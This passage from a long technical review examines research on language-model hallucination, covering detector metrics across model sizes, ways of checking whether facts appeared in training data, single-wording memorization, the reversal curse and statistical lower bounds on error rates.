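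The comparison between Hron and colleagues' two tasks has the same problem. Token detectors were more accurate in most cases, while sentence detectors had higher AUC-PR. An answer contains at most one token labeled "hallucinated" but may contain several correct ones, so errors are rarer among tokens than among answers. That alone would raise token detectors' accuracy and lower their AUC-PR. The comparison between full and head detectors is sound because, within each task, both judged the same language model's answers.

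### What the detector result supports

Hron and colleagues seem to have been partly aware of the problem. They acknowledge as a limitation that the imbalance between wrong and correct answers strongly affected the detectors, and that they made no adjustment for it beyond using AUC-PR. Since AUC-PR doesn't remove the effect, some of the decline for larger models probably occurs because they make fewer errors. The paper doesn't establish whether any decline would remain without this effect.

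The result still suggests that with a more reliable language model, a larger share of a detector's flags will tend to be false alarms, so a person who checks the flagged answers will find fewer real errors for the same effort. Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall curves for rare events because these curves show the share of false alarms directly. But a low AUC-PR doesn't mean that the detector misses more errors. In the table above, it misses 100 errors in the first column and 10 in the second.

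McDermott and colleagues reject the common view that AUC-PR is generally better than AUROC when one class is rare, and argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter to the user. Whoever is right, AUROC meets a requirement for comparing detectors across language models with very different error rates, because it stays the same when only the error rate changes.

The AUROC of each language model's detector would therefore be the most useful missing number, and calculating it wouldn't require new training. A point on a precision-recall curve with precision p and recall r corresponds to this false-alarm rate:

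f = r × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p

The researchers could have used the hallucination rates they already had to convert one kind of curve into the other. If the AUROC were about the same for small and large models, the claim that larger models' errors are harder to detect would mostly reflect how rare those errors are.

If the AUROC also fell with model size, the cause could still be that the detectors for larger models had fewer wrong answers to learn from. For the same total number of answers, a hallucination rate of 5% gives a detector only a tenth as many wrong answers as a rate of 50%. To rule this out, the researchers would need to retrain the detectors with equal numbers of wrong and correct answers for every language model. They also found it hard to choose training settings that suited all of the sentence detectors, so some may have done worse than they could have. If the AUROC still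 fell with model size after these checks, that would be good evidence that larger models make errors that are harder to recognize, for instance because the facts they still get wrong have the most plausible alternatives.

### Later evidence on model size and detection

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report AUROC for models of different sizes. None of them trains models on a known set of facts and then tests detectors on the models' answers, as Hron and colleagues did, so they provide only indirect evidence about the claim.

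The clearest trend is in the opposite direction, with detection improving as models get larger. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained simple detectors, called probes, on the internal activations of 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC rose from between 0.86 and 0.91 for models below 2 billion parameters to almost 0.98 for the largest. The study gave every model the same factual and hallucinated texts, so differences in error rates can't explain the trend.

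However, the models hadn't written those texts. Lee and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which a model with 7 billion parameters answered 817 questions itself. The signal that separated supplied texts with an AUROC of 0.943 fell to 0.477 on the model's own answers, which is no better than chance. A probe trained on such answers might do better, but the result shows that detecting false statements in supplied texts is a different problem from detecting a model's own errors. Hron and colleagues' claim concerns a model's own errors.

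Studies of models' own answers show no consistent trend with model size. *ICR Probe* (2025) compares versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 14 billion parameters and describes the signals its detector uses as "largely scale-invariant". *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe recognized errors in step-by-step reasoning with an AUROC of 0.953 for a model with 3 billion parameters, 0.669 at 7 billion, 0.762 at 14 billion and 0.977 at 72 billion. The paper suggests that differences in training caused the dip. Comparing only the two smallest models would suggest that larger models' errors are harder to detect, while comparing only the two largest would suggest the opposite.

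Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, come closest to the missing measurement for short factual answers. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions each and tried to detect the wrong answers in two ways. One was a probe on the model's activations, and the other was simply the probability that the model had assigned to its own answer:

| Model | Parameters | Wrong answers | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the answer's probability |
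|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 86.8% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 90.4% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 79.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 66.7% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 70.7% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 56.2% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 35.9% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The four Pythia models are the most useful comparison because they were trained on the same text. The answer's probability detects errors better in the larger models, though it hardly improves after 1.4 billion parameters. The probe improves up to that size and then gets worse. With 500 questions, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. The paper's text and table also give different values for the gap between the two methods on Pythia-6.9B. Still, the larger models' errors don't look harder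 to detect from the answer's probability.

Roy and colleagues didn't check whether the answers to their questions were in the training text, so some wrong answers may concern facts that the model never saw. Such errors may be easier to recognize than errors about seen facts, because the model has no strong candidate answer. If the mix of these two kinds of error changes with model size, the AUROC will change even if each kind remains as detectable as before. Hron and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only seen facts, so calculating the AUROC in their experiment would still be worthwhile.

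Some evidence from long answers supports their claim. In the single-author preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) reports that wrong claims by larger models have lower semantic entropy, a warning sign that is high when repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. For the first unsupported claim in a run, semantic entropy averaged 0.365 for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.255 for one with 8 billion. For unsupported claims that directly followed another, the figures were 0.264 and 0.167, respectively.

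A detector that flagged every claim above a fixed level of entropy would therefore miss more of the larger model's errors. But larger models may also give more consistent answers when they are right. If the entropy of supported claims falls just as much, a detector with a threshold set for each model would work equally well on both. Chakrabarti's comparison doesn't test this because it covers only unsupported claims.

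## Applying the verbatim test to ordinary text

Hron and colleagues could look up whether a model had trained on a fact because their data consisted of labeled triplets. Web pages have no such labels, so a researcher running the same test on an ordinary model has to decide what counts as finding a fact. Kalai's real birthday, written as a day and a month, must appear on a huge number of pages, nearly all unrelated to him, so the search has to tie the answer to the question. Researchers usually do this by looking for an exact string of words or for documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

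Researchers need the training text to apply the verbatim test, but most developers don't publish it. Some therefore work with the few models whose data are public, and others search a substitute such as Wikipedia.

### Searching for exact words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and all of the model's training data. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who proposed the unified definition.) The tool works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. The training data for the 32-billion-parameter version contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the text used in later stages of training.

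Scanning that much text for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called infini-gram. The index treats the text from each position onward as one entry and sorts the entries alphabetically, as in a dictionary. All the entries that begin with "Dante was born in" then form one continuous block, and the number of entries in the block is the number of times the phrase occurs. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so finding a block among 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps. If a phrase never occurs, the entry that matches the most of it from the start is one of the two next to where the phrase would have been. A single lookup therefore shows how much of a sentence, starting from a given word, appears somewhere in the training text.

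OLMoTrace searches the training data for matches starting at every token of the answer and collects the longest ones, none of which may run past the end of a sentence. To select the most distinctive matches, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. An average answer of 458 tokens gets 23 matches, with up to ten documents for each, in about 4.5 seconds. Because of this filter, a phrase that OLMoTrace doesn't highlight may still be in the training data.

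In one example, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and the tool found those words in the training data. Liu and colleagues advise users to open the documents, since words can mislead out of context and some websites are unreliable. They also warn against treating matching text as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

The highlighting can also mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, which can create a passage that no training document contains. Suppose a model falsely writes "Dante was born in Ravenna", the city where he died. If one document contains "Dante was born in" and another contains "was born in Ravenna" about someone else, the merged highlight could cover the whole sentence. The tool described in that paper also looks up the complete output, which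 would show that no training document contains the sentence.

Exact search also fails when the training text states the same content in different words. Computer code offers some evidence of how much this matters, because renaming the variables changes the text but not what the program does. In preliminary tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), after variables were renamed, OLMoTrace did well at finding the source of 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it trailed a rival method by 30 to 45 percentage points on a score for how high the true source ranked. Each changed name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share. These figures don't carry over directly to prose, which has no fixed set of names to swap, but a paraphrase breaks up a match in the same way.

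### Counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer

An older method counts the documents that mention both names, regardless of the wording between them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used it in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* to test whether models answer a question better when more of their training documents are relevant to it. They first ran software over 2.1 terabytes of training text to recognize people, places and other named things, and to link different names for the same thing. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. Then, for the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

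BLOOM is a family of open models with public training data. On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and over 55% when around 10,000 did. Counting only the documents that mention the subject, or only those that mention the answer, predicted accuracy less well. Neither count predicted accuracy for questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times.

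Questions about rare facts are probably not unusually confusing. Kandpal and colleagues checked this on Natural Questions, another question set, which human annotators had answered with the relevant text in front of them. The annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. This doesn't show whether those questions are harder to answer from memory.

The counts are fairly good for comparing groups of questions but poor for deciding whether a model's training data contained one particular fact. Kandpal and colleagues picked 300 TriviaQA questions and read one counted document for each. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. One question was which New York building by William Van Alen was the world's tallest brick building in 1930. A document could mention that he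 designed the Chrysler Building without giving its height or saying that it was made of brick.

If each counted document independently had a 33% chance of containing the answer, the answer would be missing for 67% of questions with one counted document and about 2% of questions with ten. Documents about the same subject aren't independent, so the true figure for ten documents is higher. A count in the thousands is still strong evidence that the training data contained the fact, unlike a count of one or two.

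Kandpal and colleagues also discarded every question with a count of zero, because they thought the software had probably missed a name. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means their method can't identify facts that are missing from the data.

### Dante's birthplace under both checks

The table applies the two methods to Dante's birthplace. The first sentence comes from Kandpal and colleagues, and the others are invented. Each stands for the relevant part of a separate document.

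| Text in the document | Does it give his birthplace? | Search for "Dante was born in Florence" | Search for Dante and Florence in one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dante was born in Florence in what is now Italy." | yes | found | counted |
| "Dante never returned to Florence after his exile." | no | not found | counted |
| "Contestants had to guess whether Dante was born in Florence or Rome." | no | found | counted |
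| "Dante wrote the Divine Comedy. He was born in Florence." | yes | not found | counted |
| "The author of the Divine Comedy came into the world in the Tuscan capital." | yes | not found | probably not counted |

In the second and third rows, the words occur together but the text doesn't state the fact. Counting names gives the wrong result for both. Exact search correctly rejects the second row but wrongly accepts the third, because the quiz question contains the full search sentence. In the last two rows, the text states the fact but exact search misses it, once because of a pronoun and once because the sentence uses neither name.

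Shortening the search string doesn't solve the problem. "Born in Florence" would match the fourth document, but also pages about Florence Nightingale, who was also born there. Dates are a simpler case of the same problem, since a search for "October 2, 1996" misses "2nd October 1996".

A sensible procedure would be to collect candidate documents with both methods and then have a person or another model read them. This would correct the second and third rows but could still miss the fifth. It would also reintroduce the errors of judgment that Hron and colleagues avoided by using a graph.

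### Wikipedia as a substitute for unknown training data

*HalluLens* uses Wikipedia in place of secret training data. Its main test of short answers starts from 44,754 pages, sorted into ten levels of difficulty. Software picks one section from each of 500 randomly chosen pages per level, and a language model writes a question that the section answers, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". This produces 5,000 questions. A separate step extracts the answer from the section. The researchers checked a sample of these reference answers and found that 2.8% were wrong.

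The difficulty levels are meant to reflect exposure and depend on each page's harmonic centrality, which is high if many other pages can reach that page through few links. The researchers assume that the contents of such pages appear more often in training data. This is plausible for a page's subject, but the question is about a random section of the page. A page about a famous musician may be well connected and still contain details that appear nowhere else.

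Among the 13 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, GPT-4o had the highest share of correct answers, 52.6%. When it gave an answer, it was wrong 45% of the time. That is far above the 5% for Hron and colleagues' best model, but their model trained on each fact 200 times and answered prompts in the exact form of its training data. *HalluLens* questions are newly written, so a model may have stored the sentence from Wikipedia and still fail to answer.

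The substitute also changes what counts as an error. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, an answer that any part of the training data supports is not a hallucination, even if it is false. But the researchers can check answers only against the Wikipedia section. If another website in the training data names the wrong flutist and the model repeats it, the test counts the answer as a hallucination even though the definition does not. The measured hallucination rate is therefore probably somewhat higher than the rate under the definition, and nobody outside the developer can say by how much.

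Indirect evidence suggests that substitutes are good enough for some purposes. Kandpal and colleagues compared their document counts for TriviaQA across five collections of text, including Wikipedia and several large sets of web pages. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that the collections ranked the questions identically. So a fact that is common in one collection is usually common in the others. This supports using a substitute to compare widely known facts with less known ones, but it is little help with a fact that appears on a single page, which one collection may include and another may leave out.

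### Tracing errors back to a corpus

The methods so far start from a fact and ask whether the model saw it. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, start from the errors. They collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models on nine kinds of task, found the false or unsupported claims, and searched large text collections for possible sources. They sort the errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data.
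- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the training data, or the model took a correct one out of context.
- Type C: neither a correct nor an incorrect fact was there.

These roughly match the explanations that Hron and colleagues wanted to separate. Type A covers facts that the model saw but failed to reproduce, but an error can belong to both A and B. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of a collection that contains both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya.

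The clearest figures concern code. Programs often import packages, which are ready-made collections of code, and models sometimes import packages that don't exist. The researchers counted a package as hallucinated if it was missing from both the Python Package Index, the main public list, and Python's own documentation. They then searched for its name in OLMo's training data or, for models with undisclosed data, in a public collection of web text:

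| Model | Text searched | Hallucinated package names found there |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | its own training data | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

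Ravichander and colleagues class the names they found as Type B. But finding a name is much weaker evidence than finding a false claim. When they read some of the documents, they saw that a name might belong to a file in somebody's own project or to a program in another language, in which case the document contains no mistake. Some names were placeholders such as "my_class", which a model could easily produce without copying them from any particular page.

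A few of the "hallucinations" may not be errors. One name on the list, rest_framework, is the correct import name for a well-known package that the index lists as djangorestframework. Ravichander and colleagues mention such naming differences as one cause they found. The table therefore shows that about half of the names weren't new strings, but not that half of the errors came from false information.

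The other tasks use different rules for the same three types. *HALoGEN* comes closest to applying the verbatim restriction to ordinary text in a task where models named US senators when asked who had attended a particular college. The researchers analyzed 500 wrong claims about where a senator had studied. They labeled a claim Type A if the text collection contained a Wikipedia article with the senator's real education. For Type B, the senator and the wrong college had to appear together, and at least one of ten sampled documents had to support the claim. They report that the correct information was commonly present in C4, the collection they searched for the Llama models.

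In another task, models described meetings between people who couldn't have met, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. An error was Type A if each person's name appeared in a document with that person's dates of birth and death, even if no document said that the two never met. A model that knew all four dates would still have to work out that Watt died before Nietzsche was born, so a Type A error here may be a failure of reasoning. The names rarely appeared together in one document, which suggests that the models weren't copying stories of such meetings from their training text.

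For summaries, the document in the prompt is the reference, and training data matter less. The researchers read 100 hallucinated statements by the better models and found that 83% misrepresented the document and 17% added outside information. For each addition by one OLMo model, they read ten relevant training documents and found no source. In a related task, in which models rewrote difficult text in simpler words, 65% of 49 hallucinated terms occurred in the training data. Here too, a term's presence isn't evidence that any document made the false claim.

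Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that the training data could imply facts without stating them, and that their method doesn't establish causes. Both limits affect Type C most, because a search by wording can miss a source that a careful reader would recognize.

### Facts memorized in a single wording

A model can fail to answer a question even when a document in its training data plainly states the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. Each had a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a model could hardly ever guess one correctly.

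Each person's biography had six sentences. One biography began, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and then covered where she grew up, studied and worked. Software chose each sentence from about 50 templates, so the wording varied from person to person. But in the basic version each person had only one biography, so the facts about Anya always appeared in the same words and order.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on all the biographies. They then trained it further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?", along with the answers, so that it could learn what such questions require. They tested it by asking the same questions about the other half and counted only exact answers as correct. The model's training had included these people's biographies but no questions about them.

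With one biography per person, the model could recite the biographies but could hardly answer the questions. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), a companion paper, reports an average accuracy of 9.7%. The model probably guessed some of the correct answers, since many of the employers are in New York and always giving New York as the place of work would often be right. When each person had five biographies in different wordings, with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to over 96.6%. Using a larger model, training it longer or changing the later training on questions didn't have a comparable effect.

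Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference by where the model stores a fact. If Anya's biography appears in only one fixed form, the model can learn to predict her field of study from everything that comes before it, including her birth date, city and university. A question supplies only her name, which isn't enough to trigger the prediction. If the sentences appear in varying orders, her name is the only reliable clue. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's internal activations and found that training on varied biographies led it to attach the facts to the name, while training on unvaried ones led it to spread them over the rest of the text.

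Two other results show that recall also depends on text about other people. When the researchers mixed the questions about half the people into the original training, instead of saving them for later, accuracy on the other half was 86.6% even with one biography each. Giving several biographies to some people, whom the researchers call celebrities, also improved answers about people with only one. In both cases, the training text contained the same sentences about Anya as before, so a check for exposure would give the same result even though the model's ability to answer had changed.

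Later work supports the main finding. Allen-Zhu and Li report that another group confirmed it on Llama-7B, which had already undergone ordinary pretraining, and that they found similar results in a follow-up using biographies of 20 million people. Zucchet and colleagues, who reused the biographies, treat varied wording as essential for a model to acquire knowledge rather than just memorize text.

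The failure probably affects rare facts most, because there may be only one page about a private person, which other sites copy verbatim. A search tool would report many matches for that page, though the copies add no variety. Completing one of Hron and colleagues' triplets is more like reciting Anya's biography than answering a question about her.

### The reversal curse

Varied wording doesn't help if every version presents the fact in the same direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could generally answer questions only in the direction they had trained on, so they could say what Hawthorne composed but not who composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

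In one test, a version of GPT-3 trained on sentences that put the description before the name supplied the right name for about 97% of descriptions. When the prompt gave the name and asked for the description, accuracy was close to zero. The training data included many paraphrases of each statement, so a lack of variety in the wording can't explain the result. When models had learned facts with the name first and were then given the description, they assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so they weren't narrowly missing the answer. They could reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt, which suggests that the problem lies in retrieving facts from the parameters, not in understanding the relation.

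Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. When asked for a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time. When given the parent and asked for the child, it was right 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, since GPT-4's training data are secret and its later training may have made it less likely to identify private individuals. But a page that names Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother contains both names, so either method of checking exposure would count a question about her son as one whose answer was in the training data.

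*Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2, later found the same weakness in models trained from scratch. Models that could give a person's birth date could almost never name the person from the date. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once in reverse order with names kept intact. This greatly improved answers to reversed questions. The curse therefore results from training models only to predict forward, and developers can reduce it. Researchers who test an ordinary model should still record the direction in which the training text states each fact.

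### What exposure can establish

If a search of the training data finds documents that clearly state a fact, a researcher can conclude that the model saw it. If the search finds nothing, the data may still state the fact in other words, so the test is much better at confirming exposure than at ruling it out.

Even if a model was trained on documents that contain an answer, it may not have learned the answer from them. The most direct test is to remove those documents and retrain the model. Kandpal and colleagues did this with a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained on C4. They grouped trivia questions by how many documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, sampled 100 questions from each group, and removed all the matching documents, about 30% of C4. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had many matching documents before the removal. It did only slightly worse on questions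 that had few, because the original model was already poor at those.

This is good evidence that the documents matter as a group. It can't show which sentence the model learned an answer from, because the deleted documents also contained much other information about the same subjects. Repeating the experiment for each fact would take far too much compute, so most studies have to infer a document's influence from its presence in the training data.

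The inference is weakest when a model answers wrongly. If thousands of pages state that Dante was born in Florence and a model says Ravenna, lack of exposure is a very unlikely explanation. But the model may have failed to store the fact, or stored it in a form that this question doesn't retrieve, as with Anya's biography and Cruise's mother. It is premature to call the error a failure of memory before asking the model for the same fact in other wordings and, where possible, in the reverse direction.

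## Facts that are missing from the training data or false in it

Ordinary chatbots make errors about facts missing from their training data and errors copied from false text in it, but Hron and colleagues' restriction excludes both. Theorists have derived a minimum error rate for missing facts that holds even if all the training text is true. The best-known evidence of copied errors is a 2021 test of popular misconceptions.

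### Estimating how much is missing

The number of facts that a collection of text mentions only once can be used to estimate how much it leaves out. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose someone collects ten random mentions of birthdays: five of Albert Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of two private people's. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that came up once, so the estimated chance that the next mention will be of a new person's birthday is 2 in 10. If many names in a sample occur only once, the sample probably missed many others. Ten mentions are far too few for a good estimate, but the estimate becomes reliable as the sample grows.

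Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this method to what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern could predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. A model has to read the year somewhere, but it could work out that 572 is less than 120,523. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model can be expected to make up about half of the meals it describes.

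They assume that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that all the training text is true, that falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. For n training documents, they then show that with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ (facts that appear once)/n − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts)/(number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

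This works for lunches, which have almost endless possible falsehoods, but not for birthdays. Each birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term alone would subtract 300/364, or 82 percentage points.

### The singleton-rate bound

Kalai, Vempala and colleagues derived a stronger version in 2025 that also covers questions and refusals. In their model, questions come from a fixed distribution in which some people's birthdays come up far more often than others'. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so knowing Einstein's birthday doesn't help predict Curie's. The training data are N question-and-answer pairs drawn at random from the same distribution. Each pair gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", and every answer has only one written form.

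The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. For any method of training, the following then holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate on new questions from the same distribution, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration.

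In the example that Kalai and colleagues give, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a model that has only been through pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact minimum is slightly lower and depends on the amount of data. For a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, it is:

| Birthday mentions in the training data (N) | Subtracted for the number of wrong dates | Subtracted for sampling error | Minimum error rate |
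|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to about the singleton rate. With 10 billion mentions, the best error rate for a calibrated model is therefore between 19.3% and about 20%. *Innovation* (2026) points out that results of this type contain two claims: that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and that its hallucination rate is close to the share of facts that are missing. The second claim is more useful because, as Kalai and Vempala note, any model that gives every string positive probability will hallucinate occasionally, which hardly matters if the probability of hallucinating is tiny.

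The phrase "20% of birthday facts" is ambiguous, because the singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. In the sample of ten mentions, two of the four people appear once, so the singleton rate is 20% even though they are half of the people. Famous people also count for more in the error rate, because questions about them come up more often. A test with one question per person would give rarely mentioned birthdays more weight and would probably show a higher error rate.

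### Why a calibrated model has to guess

The proof relates producing a correct date to recognizing one. It uses a list of statements about birthdays, half of them true and half with a random wrong date, and counts the model as accepting a date if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. For a person who isn't in the training data, the model has no information about which date is right, so on average it does no better than chance. If 20% of the statements are about such people, the model will misjudge about 10% of the list.

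The model's error rate in producing dates is at least about twice its error rate in judging whether dates are correct, minus small corrections. If it accepts a wrong date, it will produce that date with probability above 1/364. If it rejects true dates, it produces errors because it is calibrated. Suppose 20% of the answers in real text are dates to which the model gives a low probability. A calibrated model must also produce low-probability dates about 20% of the time, and nearly all of them will be wrong, because each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

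δ is the gap between how often the model produces answers that it rates above 1/364 and how often real text contains those answers. For example, suppose the text always gives a date, and a model recalls every birthday it has seen but answers "I don't know" to the remaining 20% of questions. It makes no errors. However, all of its answers are ones it rates highly, compared with 80% of those in real text, so δ is 20% and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

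Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If δ weren't close to zero, raising or lowering all the high probabilities together would reduce the average prediction error, and training would tend to make that change. Later training has other goals, and OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration after pretraining but worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no later training. DeepSeek-V3 had further training before it gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, so the bound doesn't explain why it guessed instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guessing mainly to how tests award points.

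The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), keeps the claim that pretraining creates a statistical pressure to hallucinate.

Experiments are needed to test whether real models fit the assumptions, though not to support the mathematics itself. Such tests are hard because a fact can be worded in so many ways that calculating a model's total probability for it may be infeasible. Kalai and Vempala suggest experiments with synthetic facts that have a standard wording. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) use facts about films, so naming Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two* counts as a hallucination. They focus on how the singleton rate, miscalibration and hallucination vary together rather than on whether the exact bound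 holds.

### Why seen facts can still have a low error rate

The bound uses the number of singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, to estimate how many other facts the data is missing. The unavoidable errors are about those missing facts. It is easy to misread the bound as a claim that models get singletons wrong, but the model did see those facts.

To show how low the error rate can go, Kalai and colleagues use a method that memorizes every answer in the training data, including the singletons, and picks a random date for everyone else. With a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is 0% on seen birthdays and 364/365 on unseen ones, or about 20% overall. So the low error rates that Hron and colleagues found on seen facts don't conflict with the bound.

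The bound doesn't apply to their knowledge graph because it assumes random draws, and the researchers included each triplet exactly once per epoch instead of drawing facts at random from a larger set of mentions. Counting one pass through the data gives a singleton rate of 100%, so the bound would seem to predict errors on nearly every fact, but their best model was wrong only about 5% of the time on seen facts.

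Suppose a graph has 100 million triplets, and compare two ways of using it for training:

| How the training data are made | Facts that appear once, as a share of training examples | Facts that are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million random draws, with repeats allowed | 37% | 37% |
| each triplet listed once | 100% | 0% |

The singleton rate correctly estimates the share of missing facts when the training data is drawn at random, but not when it is the full list. Each triplet in the list is a singleton, so the estimate is 100%, although nothing is missing. Counting triplets again in every epoch wouldn't make the estimate meaningful. The singleton rate would drop to 0% in the second epoch, which happens to be correct here, but it would do so for any data set that a model goes through twice, however many facts were missing.

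The facts that Hron and colleagues held out don't fit the bound's assumption that each possible answer is equally likely very well either. Under that assumption, a guess at an unseen birthday would be wrong 364 times in 365. Some of Hron and colleagues' models were wrong only about half the time on unseen facts, presumably because many predicates have a few common answers. Kalai and Vempala expect fewer hallucinations in such cases, such as when a model has to guess the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day.

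The bound also doesn't explain errors about seen facts. Kalai and Vempala say there is "no statistical reason" for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that usually appear more than once. They give the example of references to books and articles, which authors, institutions and indexes all repeat. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause, because the same parameters must also store many other kinds of information. Hron and colleagues' experiment measures this kind of failure, so it is more relevant to invented references than the singleton rate is.

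The bound holds for any training method and any number of parameters, so a bigger model can't get around it. More text would help if it reduced the singleton rate, but it might not. In many kinds of data, a few items are very common and most are rare. Kalai and Vempala note that as such a data set grows, the share of items appearing exactly once often stays about the same. Developers also remove duplicate pages, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

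### Confident answers about unseen people

The bound concerns how often a model is wrong, not how confident it is. A calibrated model could spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models didn't do this for people who weren't in the training data.

One study trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, 64,000 by default, and tested it on 16,000 others. It compared the model's average prediction error with that of an ideal model that gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency and has no information about any individual. If the trained model has a higher error than the ideal model on unseen people, it must be putting too much probability on wrong answers.

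For example, suppose there are four equally common universities, and two models have to name the one that an unseen person attended:

| Probabilities that the model gives | Wrong answers | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each university | 75% | 1.39 |
| 85% for one picked at random, 5% for each of the others | 75% | 2.29 |

The prediction error here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right university. Both models are right one time in four, so counting wrong answers can't distinguish them. The second is much more misleading because it names the same wrong university almost every time someone asks.

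Zucchet and colleagues' model became more like the second one. Its prediction error on unseen people rose above the baseline at about the time it began to learn facts about the people in its training data. It was less confident about unseen people than about those it had seen, so its probabilities could help a detector somewhat. Zucchet and colleagues describe this as a preliminary exploration, and their model was small.

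Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean overconfident predictions about facts that are absent or rare in the training data. The first model in the table wouldn't be hallucinating by that definition, although three-quarters of its answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues would count any plausible but wrong answer from either model as a hallucination.

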